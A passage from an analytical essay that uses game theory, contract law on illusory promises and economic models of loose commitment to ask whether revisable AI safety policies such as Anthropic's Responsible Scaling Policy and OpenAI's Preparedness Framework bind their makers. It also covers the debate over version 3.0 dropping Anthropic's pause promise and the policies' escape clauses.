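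In this version of the game, nobody relies on the promise, so nobody is let down. But the critics complain that people did rely on the RSP. The game can account for this if outsiders are unsure what kind of developer they face. Suppose they think the developer will keep its promise with probability *p*. Their expected payoff from relying on the promise is then 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*), which is positive if *p* is above 0.4. So relying on the promise can be the best choice even for an outsider who thinks the developer is somewhat more likely to break it than to keep it. Confident assurances from employees could easily raise *p* from 0.3 to 0.5. If the developer then drops the promise, it gets its best payoff and the outsider gets the worst.

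Habryka gave a possible example of such reliance. He had often argued that China would simply steal the most powerful American models. People answered that he was wrong because Anthropic had committed to security against such theft, and they planned accordingly. He also thought the promise had benefited Anthropic's employees by making it more acceptable to work there. Karnofsky replied to similar complaints that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, or who had made important plans because of it. Nobody in the exchange gave a count, so the size of the loss is unknown.

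### Hobbes and promises to oneself

The idea that people cannot bind themselves if they can also release themselves is much older than AI. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that a sovereign is not subject to the laws of the state. The sovereign makes the laws and can repeal any that trouble him, so even before he repealed a law, "he was free". Hobbes held more generally that "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound", because anyone who can bind can also release.

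Hobbes's argument is weak where it infers that someone who can free himself from an obligation is already free of it. A town council can repeal its parking rules, but a councillor who parks illegally on Monday still owes the fine if the council does not meet until Thursday. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a similar explanation of how lawmakers can bind themselves in *The Concept of Law* (1961). They make a law in their official capacity, and it then applies to them as private persons. Hobbes's argument works best for a ruler who needs nobody's agreement and can change the law at once. A developer is in a similar position if its board can replace a policy the same day it becomes inconvenient.

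Philosophers have had much the same argument about promises to oneself. Marcus Singer argued in *On Duties to Oneself* (1959) that anyone who owed something to himself could release himself at will, as Schelling later argued about vows. Since Singer thought that nobody can release himself from an obligation, he concluded that there are no duties to oneself in the strict sense. Daniel Muñoz replied in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself* (2020) that people can release themselves, and that this is not incoherent. A creditor can forgive a debt at any moment, but the debtor owes the money until she does.

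If Muñoz is right, a person can have an obligation that they are able to cancel. That matters for whether someone who ignores a promise without cancelling it does wrong. But it gives outsiders little reason to expect the promise to survive, because a person who wants to be rid of it can cancel it.

Someone who gives up on a promise to exercise will harm his own health, so he has some reason to hesitate, but when a developer drops a safety promise, much of the risk falls on other people.

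### Illusory promises in contract law

Courts have ruled on promises that their makers can amend. They generally enforce a bargain only if each side gives or promises something in return, and a promise that leaves its maker free not to perform does not count. Lawyers call such a promise illusory, which a seminar paper from the law firm Cooper & Scully defines as one that "will not bind the promisor". Many of the cases come from Texas, where employers have asked workers to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, while keeping the right to change the arrangement.

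The Texas Supreme Court upheld such an arrangement in *In re Halliburton* (2002). James Myers had worked for a company in the Halliburton group for about thirty years when it announced its arbitration programme in November 1997. Anyone who kept working after 1 January 1998 would be accepting the programme. The company demoted Myers later that year, and he sued, alleging race and age discrimination. He argued that the company's promise to arbitrate was illusory because it could modify or end the programme.

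Chief Justice Phillips (2002), in *In re Halliburton Company and Brown & Root Energy Services*, rejected this argument because the company could change the programme's rules for future disputes but could not use that power to escape a dispute it already faced. An amendment could not apply to a dispute that the company already knew about. If the company ended the programme, it had to give ten days' notice, and disputes that had already arisen would still go to arbitration.

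Ten years later, a federal appeals court applying Texas law reached the opposite result. John Carey, a former sales representative for a chain of gyms, sued for unpaid overtime, and the company tried to compel arbitration under its employee handbook. The handbook let the company revise its terms by official written notice, and nothing prevented a revision from applying to a dispute already under way. Judge Prado (2012) wrote in *Carey v. 24 Hour Fitness, USA, Incorporated* that the company was holding employees to the promise "while reserving its own escape hatch". The court found the promise illusory, so Carey did not have to arbitrate.

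The gym had argued that notice was enough to make its promise real, and that employees who disliked a change could quit. Prado answered that even ten days' notice might let an employer escape claims already in progress, unless another rule protected those claims. Quitting also would not help an employee whose dispute had arisen before the change. The gym's position was even weaker because its revisions could apparently take effect almost as soon as it announced them.

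The effect of notice alone is less settled. In *Torres v. S.G.E. Management* (2010), also before the Fifth Circuit, a company could amend its agreement at its "sole discretion". The plaintiffs conceded that they would have to arbitrate if the company owed them 30 days' notice of any change, so the court had to decide whether it did. The court found that changes took effect immediately and that nothing protected pending disputes, and held the promise illusory. Prado acknowledged that notice may be sufficient under Louisiana law.

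The courts therefore ask only whether the promisor can get out of the promise once it falls due, whereas Hobbes asked whether it could ever get out. Schelling's board of directors passes the same test because it cannot meet before the sale closes.

Anthropic's RSP would fail it, as the gym's handbook did, because the company need not give notice of a change. Anthropic's own history of the policy shows that each version from 3.0 to 3.3 was announced and took effect on the same day. The amendment clause also does not exempt a model that has already crossed a threshold, which is the closest equivalent to a dispute already under way.

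This is only an analogy, because the RSP is not a contract with the public, and statutes on AI frameworks may impose duties that contract law does not. The legal remedy also would not help outsiders much. When a court finds an employer's promise illusory, it releases the employee from the bargain rather than forcing the employer to perform. For a safety policy, the equivalent is that the engineer can resign and the legislator can resume drafting the law.

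A developer could adopt the limits that saved Halliburton's programme. Its framework could say that any revision that loosens it takes effect after 30 days and never applies to a model that had already reached the relevant threshold. The developer could not then rewrite a requirement after finding that a model had triggered it, but it could still amend the policy in advance if it expected a model to trigger an expensive requirement. Thomas recalled that Anthropic's staff could read early discussion of something like version 3.0 in January 2025, more than a year before the company adopted that version. A 30-day delay would hardly have affected that revision.

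### The price of revising

Some critics who call the RSP empty still think that revising it had consequences for its maker. Mowshowitz writes that walking back even a soft promise "involves paying a price". He describes people's anger at a broken commitment as the mechanism meant to enforce it, and objects that Karnofsky treated that anger as another reason to stop making commitments.

In the game, whether the developer keeps its promise depends on how much it loses by amending its policy. Call this loss *c*, so that the developer gets 4 − *c* if it drops a promise the outsider has relied on. If *c* is 1, the promise is no longer cheap talk in the economists' sense, because dropping it lowers the developer's payoff. But the developer still gets 3 by dropping the promise and only 2 by keeping it, so it will drop it, and the outsider still has no reason to rely on it. The developer keeps its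 promise only if *c* is more than 2.

To call the promise cheap talk, the critics must therefore show that the developer loses nothing by amending it. They can show that the promise will not hold with a weaker claim, that the developer loses less by amending it than by keeping it. Hobbes, Singer and the Texas courts do not help them establish this, because they dealt with who has the power to release a promisor, and when, but not with what someone loses by using that power.

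Karnofsky objected to the suggestion that Anthropic could revise the RSP at any time, because he had first pushed for version 3.0 a year earlier and the work had been long and difficult. But he also thought the next revision should be somewhat easier. Another commenter, I.M.J. McInnis, was not reassured, and summed up Karnofsky's answer as saying that the commitments had been inconvenient to revise and ought to be more convenient.

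## The view that a promise binds as far as revising it is costly

The reply to the cheap-talk argument is that revising a promise can take work and make people angry. A developer that can change its policy still has to draft the change, get it approved, publish it and face the people who relied on the old text. Its revision cost is everything it loses by changing the promise rather than keeping it. On this view, a promise binds its maker whenever the revision cost exceeds the gain from dropping the promise.

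In the reliance game, any revision cost above 2 is enough to make the developer keep its promise. The outsider can foresee this, and so relies on the promise. They end up with payoffs of 3 and 2, the same as if the developer could not amend the promise. The developer never incurs the cost, because it never revises.

In this game, a revision cost of 1.9 would achieve nothing, and a cost of 250 would achieve no more than a cost of 2.5. Schelling's bet on the house had the same kind of threshold, at $4,000. Commitment still comes in degrees, because the gain from dropping a promise varies between situations, and a higher revision cost keeps the promise in place in more of them.

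### Commitments that a bargainer can buy back

Economists have included this idea in formal versions of Schelling's theory. *Commitment Tactics* (2009), a chapter on bargaining, calls bargainers' positions partial commitments because bargainers can revoke them, but doing so may be costly.

*A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982) presents an early model. Two people divide a sum of money. Each announces a demand, and if the demands add up to more than the sum, each decides whether to stand firm or back down at a cost. According to *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* (Dutta, 2012), Crawford assumed that the bargainers do not know these costs when they make their demands, that each learns their own before deciding whether to back down, and that the cost is the same however much they concede. Crawford used the model to study why bargaining fails.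 Two people can each take a tough position, find that backing down is too costly, and leave with nothing.

An AI developer is probably in a similar position when it publishes a promise, since it can't know how staff, customers and legislators will react if it withdraws the promise years later. Outsiders don't know either. In the reliance game, an outsider should rely on the promise if the chance that the revision cost will exceed 2 is greater than 40%. If the cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 4, that chance is 50%, so the outsider relies on the promise, even though the developer will drop it half the time. If the range is 0 to 3 instead, the chance falls to a third and the outsider does better not to rely on the promise.

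In Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen's (2008) model, as Dutta notes, attempting a commitment is costly. If two bargainers both attempt one, and each attempt succeeds independently with probability *q*, both are bound with probability *q*², which is 49% when *q* = 0.7. A cost of this kind can deter people from making commitments lightly, but it doesn't help them keep one. For example, the months that a developer's staff spend writing a safety policy are spent whether or not the developer later drops it.

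In *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (Muthoo, 1996), the bargainers know from the start the cost of revoking their commitments, which rises with the size of the concession. Under certain assumptions, the model has a single equilibrium, in which a bargainer gets a larger share the more each further increase in their concession would cost them.

Dutta got a similar result from a simpler game, in which the bargainers cannot renegotiate after their first demands. If two players are dividing $100 and each loses $1 in revoking costs for every $1 they concede, they agree in equilibrium on a split that gives each between $33 and $67. If the first player's cost rises to $3 for every $1 conceded, that player gets between $60 and $80. In both cases the players make compatible demands, so neither pays a revoking cost.

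A player who demands too much can lose from it, because leaving the opponent so little makes it easy for him to stand firm. Suppose two players are dividing $100, and backing down costs each of them $1 for every dollar conceded. If the first demands $80 and the second answers by demanding $45, their demands exceed the sum by $25. The second player would receive $20 and lose $25 by backing down, so he would rather have no deal. The first would receive $55 and lose $25, which leaves her $30, so she backs down.

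These results support the general claim that a revocable commitment can have real force. But they take the revoking cost as given, and a developer has some influence over its own. For example, if it regularly describes its policy as a living document, people may be less outraged when it removes a promise. A developer also has different incentives from a bargainer, who wants a high revoking cost until the deal is done. The developer benefits from a high cost while it is trying to win people's trust, but would prefer a low one once they have relied on it.

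### Costs that rise as a deadline approaches

A plan may become more costly to change over time. In *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment*, Caruana and Einav (2008) studied players who announce in advance what they will do on a fixed date. The players may change their announcements as often as they like, but each change costs more the later they make it. This cost makes the announcements "credible rather than cheap talk".

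In one of their examples, a firm that already serves a market faces a rival that may enter when the market reopens. The existing firm can choose whether to prepare to fight the rival. Each cell lists the existing firm's profit first.

| | Rival enters | Rival stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Existing firm fights | 2, −10 | 10, 0 |
| Existing firm does not fight | 5, 3 | 12, 0 |

Time runs from 0 to 20, and changing plans at time *t* costs *t*. After time 10, neither firm changes plans, because no change could gain it more than 10. Suppose that just before time 5 the rival plans to enter and the existing firm does not plan to fight. The existing firm can pay almost 5 to switch to fighting. It would then not switch back, since that would cost about 5 and gain it only 3. The rival would lose 10 if it entered and the existing firm fought, so it would pay about 5 to withdraw. The existing firm's profit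 would then rise from 5 to 10, a gain slightly larger than the cost of switching.

The rival can work this out from the start, so it never plans to enter. The existing firm earns 12 without fighting, and neither firm pays to change its plans. Caruana and Einav explain that when each side waits for the other to give way, the side with less to gain from switching becomes committed first. The existing firm is committed to fighting from time 3, while the rival can still profitably withdraw until time 10.

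Caruana and Einav's argument fits a safety policy only partly. They assume a fixed deadline, by which the cost of switching exceeds anything a player could gain. A developer's revision cost may well rise as more people rely on its promise, but so may the gain from dropping the promise, for instance when the developer has finished an expensive model and wants to sell it. The promise gets stronger only if the cost rises faster than the gain.

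In their model, players also have a reason to change plans early, before doing so becomes harder. A developer that expects a promise to be too burdensome to keep has the same reason to remove it before an AI model triggers it.

Sometimes, though, a player does best by waiting. In another of their examples, a player starts with a plan he intends to abandon. He holds to it until his opponent's switching cost reaches 7, which locks the opponent in, and then pays 7 to switch. He ends up with 13 − 7 = 6, instead of the 1 he would have received by following his preferred plan throughout. So even a large revision cost doesn't show that a promise constrained its maker. The maker might willingly pay it after others have relied on the promise, for instance by moving house for a job or letting a bill lapse.

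### Promises that sometimes break

Macroeconomists have studied how useful a promise is when everyone knows its maker might abandon it. They call this loose commitment or quasi-commitment. Suppose a shock pushes up prices. A central bank can promise to hold demand down for a while after the shock has passed. If firms believe this, they expect lower inflation and raise their prices less now, so the bank needs only a mild recession to control inflation. But once the shock has passed, the bank would rather let the economy recover immediately.

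Schaumburg and Tambalotti (2003; journal version 2007), in *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy*, imagined that a new central banker might take over in any quarter, with a fixed probability that everyone knows. The new banker discards the old plan and makes the best new one. The economy gets 75% of the benefit of a perfectly reliable promise if plans last six quarters on average, and 90% if they last three and a half years. A plan expected to last only two quarters cuts the volatility of inflation by more than half.

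The 75% and 90% figures depend on giving fluctuations in output very little weight compared with inflation. When Schaumburg and Tambalotti gave the two equal weight, plans had to last nearly five years (19 quarters) on average to secure 75% of the benefit, though two years was enough for half.

*Loose Commitment*, a study of taxes by Debortoli and Nunes, found much less benefit from an unreliable promise. In their model, a government promises low taxes on capital because it wants people to invest. Once people have invested, the government is tempted to tax the capital they have built up. If it always keeps its promises, it does best with no tax on capital at all. The table shows the model's long-run averages when the government sometimes breaks its promises.

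| Chance each year that the government keeps its promises | Average tax on capital | Share of the extra capital that full commitment would bring |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 75% | 13.1% | 31% |
| 50% | 16.3% | 12% |
| 25% | 17.8% | 4% |
| 0% | 18.7% | 0% |

If a government has a 75% chance each year of keeping its plans, they last four years on average, but the economy ends up much closer to no commitment than to full commitment. Full commitment would be worth as much to households as a 3.65% increase in private consumption, and most of that gain comes only when promises are already very reliable. In the published version, *Fiscal policy under loose commitment*, Debortoli and Nunes (2010) also report that the average tax on capital income stays above zero even in the long run.

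Debortoli and Nunes suggested that monetary and fiscal policy might differ in this respect, but later work makes that explanation doubtful. Debortoli, Maih and Nunes (2014), in *Loose Commitment in Medium-Scale Macroeconomic Models*, used a larger model of monetary policy with more of the frictions found in real economies. They found that a central bank with little credibility gains little from a modest improvement, while one with high credibility loses a lot from a slight loss of it. The answer therefore depends on the details of the model even within monetary policy, and there is little reason to expect a single figure to carry over to AI.

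The reliance game is more like the model of taxes. If the developer keeps its promise with probability 0.9, an outsider who relies on it has an expected payoff of 2.5, which is 83% of the 3 they would get if the promise were certain to be kept. The expected payoff falls to 1.75 (58%) at a probability of 0.75, and to 0.5 (17%) at 0.5. At 0.4 or below, the outsider gains nothing. A developer with a poor reputation might therefore have to become much more reliable before outsiders benefited at all.

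A promisor may also be able to make itself more reliable. In an extension of the model of taxes, Debortoli and Nunes let the chance of keeping promises rise with the country's stock of capital. The government in the model then cut taxes on capital to encourage investment, partly so that it would be more likely to keep its future promises. On average, it kept its promises about 74% of the time, compared with 50% in the baseline version. The first RSP's call for Anthropic to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause was based on a similar idea.

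An important limitation of these models for judging safety promises is that, in the basic versions, promises break at random, however much the policymaker would gain by breaking them. Schaumburg and Tambalotti acknowledge that they are "assuming, rather than explaining, policy credibility". They also point out that the bank is more tempted to abandon a plan when it has promised a deeper recession. In the 2014 model, the gain from abandoning the plan peaks about nine quarters after a shock to wages, when output is lowest and inflation is already below target. If the bank reliably gave up at that point, firms would have little reason to expect the long recession it had promised, and the promise would do less to restrain their prices.

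### When the temptation is greatest

A developer is much more likely to break a safety promise when breaking it is profitable, which may be exactly when people need it. Suppose the gain from dropping a promise varies and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. If the revision cost is 40, the developer keeps the promise whenever the gain is below 40, which is 40% of the time.

A revision cost of 40 is no use as a commitment if the promise matters only when the gain is between 60 and 100, because the gain then always exceeds the cost. A promise to hold back a dangerous model, for example, makes little difference while the developer has no such model or no customers for it. It matters when the model is ready, competitors are close behind, and a release would bring in a lot of money.

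The developer's record could easily mislead an outsider. If the gain were below 40 on the first ten occasions, the developer would keep its promise each time, but it would drop the promise on the eleventh if the gain were 80.

Raising the revision cost to 70 makes the developer keep the promise when the gain is between 60 and 70, which is a quarter of the cases that matter. But the developer may expect outsiders to notice the change only half the time. If it loses nothing when they don't notice, the expected cost is only 35, and a developer that weighs expected gains and losses will drop the promise in every case that matters.

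| Revision cost if outsiders notice | Chance that they notice | Expected cost | Promise kept, all cases | Promise kept when the gain is 60 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 40 | 40% | 0% |
| 70 | 100% | 70 | 70% | 25% |
| 70 | 50% | 35 | 35% | 0% |
| 140 | 50% | 70 | 70% | 25% |
| 100 | 100% | 100 | 100% | 100% |

With a cost of 70, outsiders must notice more than 86% of the time for the promise to hold in any of the important cases. If they notice only half the time, the cost must be 200 for the promise to hold in all of them. The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. A moderate cost protects a promise when its maker has little reason to break it, but may not protect it at all when the maker has a strong reason to.

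For some promises, being revisable at a cost is an advantage. In Susanne Lohmann's model of a central bank, the bank's rule can be overridden at a cost, and it should be overridden in extreme cases. Whether the same is true of a promise to pause depends on whether the developer's gain from dropping it comes from new evidence that the promise was mistaken or just from the money at stake.

A developer can also choose between breaking its promise quietly and amending it in public. Suppose it would lose 150 if outsiders discovered a breach, and there is a 60% chance they would, so the expected loss is 90. If it would lose only 40 by amending the policy openly, the promise holds only while the gain from abandoning it is below 40. Heavier penalties for a breach then add nothing, because the developer would amend the promise instead. Publication makes people more likely to notice an amendment, but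 following the official procedure may also make them less angry about it, so an amendment clause could raise or lower the expected loss from abandoning a promise.

### Cost, detection and time

If this argument is right, it matters how much a developer loses by revising its promise, how likely outsiders are to notice the change, and how long approving a revision takes compared with the decision the promise is supposed to govern. These are the quantities to look for in the record of real policies.

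The size of the cost is the hardest to measure. A revision is costly to the developer if staff resign, customers leave or legislators pass stricter laws, and they would not have done so had it kept the promise. Angry comments count only if they lead to losses like these or if the developer's leaders mind the comments themselves. The paperwork for a revision probably matters little when a release is worth billions of dollars.

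A developer's choices provide some indirect evidence. If it revises a promise, its leaders presumably expected to lose less by revising it than by keeping it. They could have been wrong, and a surprisingly bad reaction might make them more careful next time. The most persuasive evidence that a promise was binding would be that a developer kept it when it plainly had a lot to gain by dropping it. Even then, the leaders might have kept it because they still agreed with it.

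Even when the developer publishes the new text, outsiders have to notice that a requirement is missing or weaker and understand what the developer may now do. A developer can greatly weaken a promise to run a test before release by redefining which models need testing, and a reader who checks only the promise would miss the change. Outsiders also have to notice in time to respond. If they discover a change a year later, the engineer may have stayed in the job for that year and the legislature may have finished its session.

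Approval time can protect a promise even if the developer loses almost nothing by revising it, as in Schelling's example of the absent board. That time should be compared with how long the developer has before the release, counted from the day it first sees that the promise will be a problem. If an amendment takes six weeks to approve, a developer that sees the problem two months ahead can have the amendment in place before the model is ready. A developer could also postpone the release until the amendment took effect, so the waiting period would delay the release by at most six weeks. A public waiting period can protect a promise better than a private one, because it gives people time to notice the proposal and object before it takes effect.

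The average life of a promise is a poor substitute for this comparison. If a developer has a one-in-six chance of dropping a promise each quarter, the promise lasts six quarters on average but has only a 23% chance of surviving two years. Anthropic's promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did lasted from September 2023 to February 2026, which is nearly ten quarters. A central bank's plan that lasted that long would have done some good in every quarter. A promise to pause may speed up work on safeguards while it lasts, but it can stop a dangerous model only if it is still in force when the developer has one.

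## The view that developers should keep the power to amend

A promise can also last too long if its maker wrote it before anyone knew enough to write a good one. The fullest public case for keeping the power to amend is Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), published when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Karnofsky regarded the first Responsible Scaling Policy as a new kind of risk management and says he would have expected it to change dramatically.

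Karnofsky thinks a rigid promise helps if its author has anticipated the future well, but otherwise makes the right decision harder later. He wants companies to get as much safety as they can for each unit of "business pain". In his view, a requirement that burdens a company heavily and achieves little takes safety staff away from better work, tempts people to satisfy its letter and ignore its purpose, and turns others against safety measures in general.

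### Guesses, incentives and rivals

The early thresholds were partly guesses. In 2023 Anthropic defined its lower safety levels in detail and left the higher ones largely blank, to fill in later. When it announced version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic reported that even the thresholds it had defined were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

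Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He concluded that he had been wrong to imagine a single line that a model would visibly cross early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough to persuade governments to act.

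Some critics answered that Anthropic should have foreseen this. In the comments on Mowshowitz's post about the change, one reader wrote that people had told the company its criteria were too vague. Another asked for examples, and whether anyone had proposed clearer criteria that looked good in hindsight, adding that they knew of no such case. The first reader could not recall a specific public complaint, and replied that proposing criteria was the job of the companies building the technology. The exchange supports Karnofsky's claim that good thresholds were hard to write, but it doesn't show that a company without them should carry on.

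Karnofsky also argues that the old RSP made it harder for Anthropic to assess risk honestly. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, and it didn't have the matching safeguards, it would have had to pause or slow down. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models fell short of the thresholds, or that the safeguards were on track. He did not think the company had made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure. When the evidence is ambiguous, a severe penalty for declaring that a model has crossed a threshold makes it more tempting to conclude that it hasn't, and outsiders then get a less accurate picture of the danger.

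Letting someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed a threshold could also relieve that pressure. Karnofsky favours outside review but considers it too experimental to promise widely. He argues that an unreasonable reviewer could do great damage, and that Anthropic's staff have so many ties to AI safety organizations that impartial reviewers are hard to find. Version 3.0 therefore required outside review of Risk Reports only in narrow circumstances.

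Karnofsky also doubts that the world would be safer if Anthropic stopped alone. He believes some companies not far behind would treat its pause as an opportunity. If Anthropic warned of danger without convincing evidence, it might look deluded, while its rivals found it easier to raise money and recruit. He adds that the leader in a race is usually the most credible person to propose a draw. He does not rule out a unilateral pause, and has a private document on the circumstances that might call for one. But he has little confidence that he could turn them into a reliable rule, because they depend on the political climate and on what evidence people would find persuasive.

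Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI thought a pause might have had the opposite effect, because it would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the risks seriously and could have prompted others to act. One of Karnofsky's commenters objected to the idea of a "cautious" developer that must keep up with incautious ones. The commenter argued that caution depends on what a company does, so a company that moves as fast as its most reckless rival is no longer cautious.

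Karnofsky's last argument is that a voluntary pause was never a main goal of these policies. He had hoped that companies would develop good practices and that governments would then require every company to follow them. Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who had defended the RSP in 2023, agreed that the case for it had depended heavily on regulation, which he now considered extremely unlikely. On this view, Anthropic had been trying out a rule meant for the whole industry and had little reason to keep following it alone.

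GovAI's analysts accept that Anthropic has a real problem if its rivals won't slow down, but think that in that case, by its own logic, it should campaign harder for regulation. Karnofsky had also observed that legislators find it easier to require what companies already do. Mowshowitz countered that, if so, a company that wants strict laws has a good reason to make strict promises and keep them.

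Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change in October 2026, in reply to a list of nine criticisms of the company by Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI. One criticism was that version 3.0 of the RSP abandoned Anthropic's unilateral promises to slow or stop. According to the summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei said the changes were necessary for flexibility. He put more weight on his own list of decisions that had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer.

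According to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026), Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when stronger safeguards against cyberattacks were in place. Amodei estimated that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting. Yet version 3.0 of the RSP, published that February, had no threshold for cyberattacks. GovAI notes that Anthropic had just removed the policy's references to cyber operations, which earlier versions had listed only as a capability under assessment. So Anthropic seems to have held back its best model over a risk that its framework did not require it to address. This supports Karnofsky's claim that people are bad at choosing the right rules in advance. It also shows that a company can hold back a model without a rule, though not that Anthropic will do so next time.

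### Rules that can be overridden at a price

Economists have a formal argument for rules that are hard, but not impossible, to set aside. In *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), Susanne Lohmann modeled a government that delegates monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. The government can override the banker, but only at a fixed cost. Lohmann found that the best cost is above zero but finite. In ordinary times the banker acts independently, because an override would not be worth the cost. After a severe shock, the banker gives way just enough that the government still has no reason to override.

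A simplified version without the banker shows why this arrangement does well. Suppose a government wants zero inflation and output 2 points above its normal level. Its loss is the square of inflation plus the square of the distance between output and that target. Each point of unexpected inflation raises output by a point. In one year out of ten, a shock moves output by 10 points, up or down with equal probability.

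If the government has full discretion, people know it will be tempted to surprise them with inflation, so they expect inflation of 2 points on average. The government then gets the inflation without any lasting gain in output. A rigid rule of zero inflation solves this problem but prevents the government from responding to a shock. The table compares full discretion and the rigid rule with a rule the government can override for a penalty of 10.

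| Arrangement | Average loss without a shock | Average loss with a shock | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid rule | 4.0 | 104.0 | 14.0 |
| Full discretion | 8.0 | 58.0 | 13.0 |
| Rule with an override cost of 10 | 4.4 | 62.2 | 10.2 |

In an ordinary year, the government would gain only about 2 by overriding the rule, so it follows the rule. After a shock, it would gain at least 31, so it overrides the rule and accepts the added loss of 10, which the table includes. Without shocks, the rigid rule would be best.

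This example is weak support for Karnofsky's case because the government in it wants what the public wants when a shock hits, and a developer may not. Suppose a developer would gain 60 by dropping a promise that new evidence has shown to be useless, and on another occasion would also gain 60 by dropping a sound promise so that it could sell a dangerous model. If the revision cost is 40 in both cases, it drops both promises, and if the cost is 80, it keeps both, so no single cost allows the useful revision and prevents the harmful one.

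The penalty for changing a promise would have to depend on the reason for the change. Karnofsky asked for something close to this when he wrote that people should scrutinize revisions on their merits, without a strong presumption that loosening a commitment is bad. If outsiders reacted mildly to good revisions and harshly to bad ones, a developer could correct its mistakes but would hesitate to weaken a sound promise. But outsiders would have to tell the two apart, and Karnofsky's own account of ambiguous tests suggests that they often couldn't.

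### Escape clauses

A developer can also separate good reasons for changing a promise from bad ones in advance, by writing an escape clause. Suppose a builder promises to finish a roof by June unless it rains on more than twenty days in May. The homeowner can judge how likely that is before hiring him, and can count the rainy days afterwards. If the contract instead lets the builder change the date whenever he likes, the homeowner has no condition to check. The open power does have the advantage of covering problems nobody foresaw, such as a shortage of tiles.

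An escape clause gives less protection when the promisor decides whether its condition has been met. If the builder's clause read "unless the weather is unsuitable", and he could decide what counted as unsuitable, he would be nearly as free as if he had the power to change the date.

METR recommended escape clauses when it introduced the idea of these policies in 2023, and Karnofsky quotes its suggested wording. Under that wording, a developer could continue despite the danger if it judged the risks from its rivals unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing them. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its work was no longer safe.

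Anthropic included a clause about competitors in the first RSP and broadened it in 2024. OpenAI added one to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025.

| Policy | When the clause applies | What the developer may do | What it must also do |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSP, September 2023 | In an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe is probably imminent, where AI would help in stopping it | Loosen its restrictions | Consult governments and make its case public as far as possible |
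| RSP, October 2024 | Another developer passes, or is about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world | Lower the safeguards it requires | Acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate |
| Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | OpenAI rigorously confirms that another developer has produced or released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust the safeguards it requires for that type of risk | Judge that this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, announce it, and stay more protective than the other developer |

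The 2023 clause was meant for something like a rogue state. After October 2024, an ordinary commercial rival with weak safeguards could be enough to trigger it. OpenAI's clause also requires the company to remain more careful than the developer whose conduct triggered it. But if that developer has hardly any safeguards, OpenAI could meet this requirement with weak ones. Each company also judges for itself whether the conditions of its clause have been met.

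These clauses could also trigger one another. If a careless developer released a dangerous system and OpenAI lowered its safeguards in response, Anthropic might then be able to cite two competitors without equivalent safeguards under the 2024 wording. One careless company could thus free several careful ones from promises they had made in good faith.

Since version 3.0, Anthropic has used what it calls "competitor-contingent commitments", under which it promises more if others do the same. According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could lower if its rivals were careless, and now starts from weaker ones that it promises to strengthen if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

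The two approaches might often lead to the same safeguards if everyone knew what the rivals were doing, but they differ when nobody is sure. The old approach kept the strong promise in force until Anthropic found that a rival was careless, whereas the new one keeps the weaker promise in force until Anthropic finds that its rivals are careful. Karnofsky says it is very hard to know how well competitors protect their models. Uncertainty is therefore probably the usual situation, which is why the change of default matters so much. Karnofsky gives this uncertainty as a reason not to promise a pause whenever evidence about competitors is missing, since Anthropic might then have to stop when nobody thought it a good idea.

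### Whether the RSP was ever unconditional

Defenders of version 3.0 point out that the old promise always had exceptions. GovAI's analysts write that the escape clause in a footnote made all of Anthropic's commitments "conditional in principle". Karnofsky says his earlier writing on if-then commitments generally discussed escape clauses and treated regulation, not voluntary action, as the goal.

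A commenter challenged Karnofsky with a line from his earlier report on such commitments, which described a developer promising to delay its work "if needed" until safeguards were ready. The commenter thought it would be odd if this carried the unstated condition "unless other groups are not also delaying". Karnofsky replied with a later passage from the same report, in which he suggested that a developer might stop following its commitments if someone who was not following them came close to building more capable models.

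Habryka, who runs LessWrong, accepted that Karnofsky had been fairly consistent, but complained that other Anthropic employees had never told him the company would follow the RSP only if its competitors adopted something similar. At most, he recalled, they had said that Anthropic would revise the policy as it learned what worked. He argued that if the promise had always depended on other companies, the RSP could have said so directly. Mowshowitz makes the same point, and describes the old clause as an emergency provision, not as a statement that Anthropic would hold back only if everyone relevant signed up.

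The wording of the clauses favours the critics here. The RSP was never unconditional, but its exception applied only if a competitor had reached a dangerous capability, or was about to, without adequate safeguards. Someone who had read every footnote in 2024 would still have expected Anthropic to pause if it got there first and no such competitor was close. Mowshowitz notes that after February 2026, Anthropic was willing to reach the thresholds first unless others had explicitly promised to hold back.

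Anthropic also changed the promise by amending the policy rather than invoking its escape clause. Karnofsky considered keeping the old RSP until the company needed the clause, but decided against it, partly because staff would have had to work from two incompatible plans in the meantime. He also expected that invoking the clause would alarm nobody and would teach other developers that they could scrap such promises as soon as they became inconvenient. He preferred what he called a principled revision. But other developers might learn the same lesson from the revision, and GovAI's analysts worried that some would use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

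### What learning can justify

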